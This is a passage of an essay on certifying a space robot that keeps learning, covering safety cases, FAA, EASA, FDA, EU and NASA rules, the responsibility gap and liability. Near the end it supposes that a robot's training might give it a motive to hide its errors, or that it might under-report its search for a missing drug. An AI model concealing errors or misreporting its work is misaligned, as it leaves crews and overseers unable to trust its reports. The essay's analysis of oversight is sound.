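2. **Requirements.** They turn this into something measurable, such as fewer than one early release in 1,000 with every type of glove on board.
3. **Data.** They show that the training examples cover those conditions, including left-handed and hesitant astronauts.
4. **Learning.** They record how they chose and trained the model, and why.
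5. **Verification.** They test it on examples that played no part in its training.
6. **Deployment.** They check that it works inside the whole robot, and arrange to monitor the assumptions.

For instance, the data stage would show if thousands of successful handovers had involved no left-handed astronaut. But the stages lead to one particular trained model, so if the robot retrains itself on board, a person or program has to repeat the work on data, learning and verification before the robot uses what it has learned.

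In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. Starting at the training stage makes sense for software agents because they can do damage before release, as OpenAI's did in July. The same reasoning applies to a learning robot, which is in training for the whole flight.

A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. A robot's makers could be tempted to assume the same of their robot, and they also want to sell it. The crew therefore needs an assessor who is free to reject the safety case and knows enough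 about machine learning to tell when to do so.

### How regulators treat a machine that changes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats systems that are trained before use and systems that keep learning during use as separate problems. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a developer can collect data while a system is in use and train a better version, but every new version must go through safety assurance before use. How often the developer can update the system therefore depends on how quickly the developer can produce that assurance.

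Even a frozen network is hard to approve. In conventional design, engineers derive each part's requirements from those of the whole aircraft, and can explain why the part is as it is. Nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network, so the FAA is exploring arguments based on three broader properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what people want, correctness means that the system does what the specification requires, and innocuity means that anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show. The robot's makers would have the same difficulty, because they can test whether it passes a wrench correctly but can't list everything else it might do with its arms.

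The FAA says that nobody can approve each version of a system that learns in use, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself. It suggests that this may take new regulations, perhaps requiring active monitoring or repeated certification. In 2024 it gave this work a lower priority and expected it to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years. Methods for safety-critical learned systems might be ready in three to five years. On that timetable, a system that learns in use would not have a settled route to approval before the second half of 2027, and probably not for some time after that.

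The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been just as cautious. Its March 2024 guidance covers only models that are "frozen" at approval. EASA also says it will at first refuse machine-learned parts in the two most critical of its five classes of aircraft equipment.

EASA also sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, it can act by itself, but a person oversees it fully, can override it and remains accountable. At Level 3, it has full authority, and people either monitor it remotely or aren't involved. EASA says accountability at Level 3 will need special thought. A robot that hands over a wrench while the astronaut watches its arm fits Level 2. When the medical officer sends the robot for the scanner and turns back to her patient, the arrangement moves towards Level 3, even though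 nobody has changed the robot, because nobody is fully overseeing it.

More recent proposals go further, but they aren't yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). These cover Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, due in 2026, is intended to add them to the rules for each area of aviation, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports. The specifications exclude systems that learn in use and systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to an industry blog, 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*. In June 2026, the agency published draft guidance that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, and it took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Covering reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean allowing a system to learn in flight, since engineers can train a system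 by trial and error and then freeze it.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the draft, describes several ideas that could be useful for a robot. One is to collect real-world data through "shadow operations". A space agency could adapt this by letting an updated robot program propose actions while the old version carries out the work, so that the crew can compare the two without risk. Another is to let an independent system take over the job of a watchful human. The draft would also relax the required level of assurance by one step, within limits, for a system that clearly makes operations safer overall. That matters for a crew, because the alternative to an imperfect robot may be an exhausted astronaut.

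The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve changes to medical devices in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to an AI-enabled device, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), discussing the December 2024 version, says this may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. According to the National Law Review, plans can also cover changes that the software makes automatically.

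A plan of this kind for the robot's grip might let the release force vary between two fixed values. It could require each new setting to pass several hundred simulated handovers with every type of glove, and say what happens if a setting fails. The robot would still need new approval before handing over scalpels. Such a plan is close to what the FAA thinks learning systems need, because the regulator approves how the system may change as well as its current version. But it works only for changes that someone can describe beforehand, and a crew might want a robot that learns precisely because it will meet problems that nobody described.

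The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, covers safety functions whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving" through machine learning. The manufacturer must involve an independent body in certifying these functions. The manufacturer must also consider hazards from the behaviour's intended evolution, keep the machine within a defined task and space, and ensure that people can correct it at any time. The EU therefore accepts in principle that a safety function may change itself, a step aviation regulators have so far mostly put off. But the regulation governs machines on the EU market, so a NASA robot would not fall under it just because it uses the same technology.

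### What NASA requires

NASA certifies crewed spacecraft under its 2017 human-rating requirements, NPR 8705.2C. The spacecraft must tolerate failures without losing the crew and provide a way to limit the harm if critical software behaves dangerously. The crew must be able to monitor and control the spacecraft where their safety depends on it, and to override automation unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

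Much of this would suit a robot crewmate. A fixed limit on force guards against dangerous software, and a stop command lets the crew override the robot. But the requirements apply to the crewed system as a whole and have no separate provisions for systems that were trained or that keep learning. If the robot's behaviour had changed by month five, NASA would have to judge whether its original approval still held, without a specific test in the human-rating rules.

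NASA would also be in an awkward position, because it would help develop the robot, buy it and certify it. Its technical authorities for engineering, safety and health report separately from project managers, which gives them some independence. They would still need people who could tell a good argument about a neural network from a bad one. The FAA has acknowledged the same need and hired specialists because its conventional aviation experience isn't enough.

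### The responsibility gap

The FAA does not want people to call AI a copilot or a crew member, and it avoids speaking of trust in AI at all. It worries that such language blurs responsibility and leads pilots to expect AI to fail the way humans do. In its view, AI "is not accountable for anything", and the designer and maintainer are accountable unless the law provides otherwise. A robot can be a crewmate without being accountable, if "crewmate" means having a role that others depend on. But the agency is right that a crew could easily start to think of a robot in that role as accountable.

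The philosopher Andreas Matthias doubted that makers and users can always be held responsible either. His argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004) applies well to the loose wrench:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. A machine that learns in use follows rules that its maker didn't write and that its user can't predict or change.
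3. So neither the maker nor the user has enough control to deserve blame for what it has learned to do.
4. The machine can't deserve blame either, so there are harms for which nobody does.

Matthias concluded that society would have to either give up machines that keep learning in use, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't close. His argument is weaker for a system that finishes learning before flight, because its maker could test the exact rule it would use.

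One reply is to assign responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), suggest that a sufficiently senior person could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. A NASA official could do the same for the robot, and would then have a strong reason to read the safety case before signing. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone deserve it. Organisations may also let the blame fall on whoever is nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A medical officer who is nominally in charge of a robot while treating a patient could easily become one.

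Responsibility can also be shared among the people involved. Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that robots usually act in collaborations that people start, supervise and can stop, so responsibility should follow people's roles in them. The maker allowed the release rule to change, the space agency accepted this, and perhaps an engineer on Earth should have noticed in the logs that handovers were getting quicker. Each of them may blame the others. A safety case can reduce that risk by naming who is responsible for each claim and assumption. The maker might answer for the grip, the crew for wearing the right gloves, and the agency for reading the logs.

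In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the technology creates a new problem, because he thinks our existing ways of holding one another responsible are varied enough to deal with it. Dog owners, for instance, can be liable for a bite even though they didn't choose what the dog learned, and a maker who releases a machine it can't predict has chosen to take that risk. In the example, the safety case stated that learning would undermine the claim about the grip. If the maker left learning switched on without a limit, it can hardly argue that the result was unforeseeable.

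This seems right whenever somebody foresaw the kind of failure, or should have. Some harms would remain that careful people had no reason to expect. Nobody deserves blame for those, just as nobody does when a bolt breaks because of a flaw that no inspection could have found. Learning machines may change how often such harms occur and how hard it is to distinguish bad luck from carelessness. Investigators can examine the surface of a broken bolt, but they have nothing comparable for a robot that has adjusted its weights every day for months unless its earlier versions were saved. Saving them should therefore be a condition of letting the robot learn.

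The gap is therefore probably real but narrow, and it concerns blame more than the duty to compensate or explain. EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants early on who remains responsible for a decision in advanced automation. Asking early is sensible because the parties can still refuse the arrangement.

### Punishment, shame and liability

Liability can give a robot's maker the same reason to take care that punishment gives people. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. Courts judging whether a product was defective must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, so the maker can be liable even when nobody deserves blame.

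Liability gives a robot's maker more reason to be careful when an injury would cost it more. Suppose a series of tests would cost the maker $2 million and cut the chance of a serious injury during the mission from 3% to 1%. If the maker expects such an injury to cost it $50 million, the tests save it $1 million on average, so it has no financial reason to run them. If it expects the injury to cost $200 million, the tests save it $4 million on average, so it has a financial reason to run them. Liability may be a weaker incentive in space than on the ground. On the International Space Station, the partner agencies and their contractors waive most claims against one another for damage, although an injured astronaut can still claim and the waiver doesn't cover wilful misconduct.

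Liability also acts earlier than shame. The flight engineer may be alone when he is tempted to sign for an inspection he didn't make, and imagining his shame if the others found out can stop him at that moment. A maker's fear of being sued acts months earlier, while engineers are deciding how much to test. For a learned system this can be nearly as good, because its behaviour rule was settled while the maker still had a reason to be careful. If the robot keeps learning, the maker's care covers only the changes the maker could foresee or prevent.

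An engineer's shame at dropping the scanner also shows the crew that he accepts the standard he failed to meet, which gives them a reason to expect more care from him. A robot's apology gives them no such reason, so they have to look for a corrected release rule or a passed test instead.

Some people will still want someone to suffer for a serious harm. John Danaher warns in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that when a robot causes the harm, there may be no proper target for this wish, and people may look for scapegoats. But punishment matters less for safety than people may think. To hear about more mistakes, the FAA generally doesn't penalise people in US aviation for unintentional violations that they promptly report to a confidential system run by NASA. A robot that feels no shame lacks that motive to hide its errors, though its training may have given it another.

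A regulator or a space agency can also withdraw its approval of a robot, which may be a stronger sanction than a fine. Dismissing a careless engineer removes one person, but withdrawing approval grounds every robot with the same software, so the maker has more to lose from one concealed fault than the engineer does. The risk of losing approval can replace the threat of punishment for jobs like handing over tools, where investigators can establish afterwards what the robot did. It is much less effective when nobody will ever know whether the robot took enough care, such as how thoroughly it searched for a missing drug before reporting that there was none left. In those cases, the crew would rely on a human colleague's conscience.
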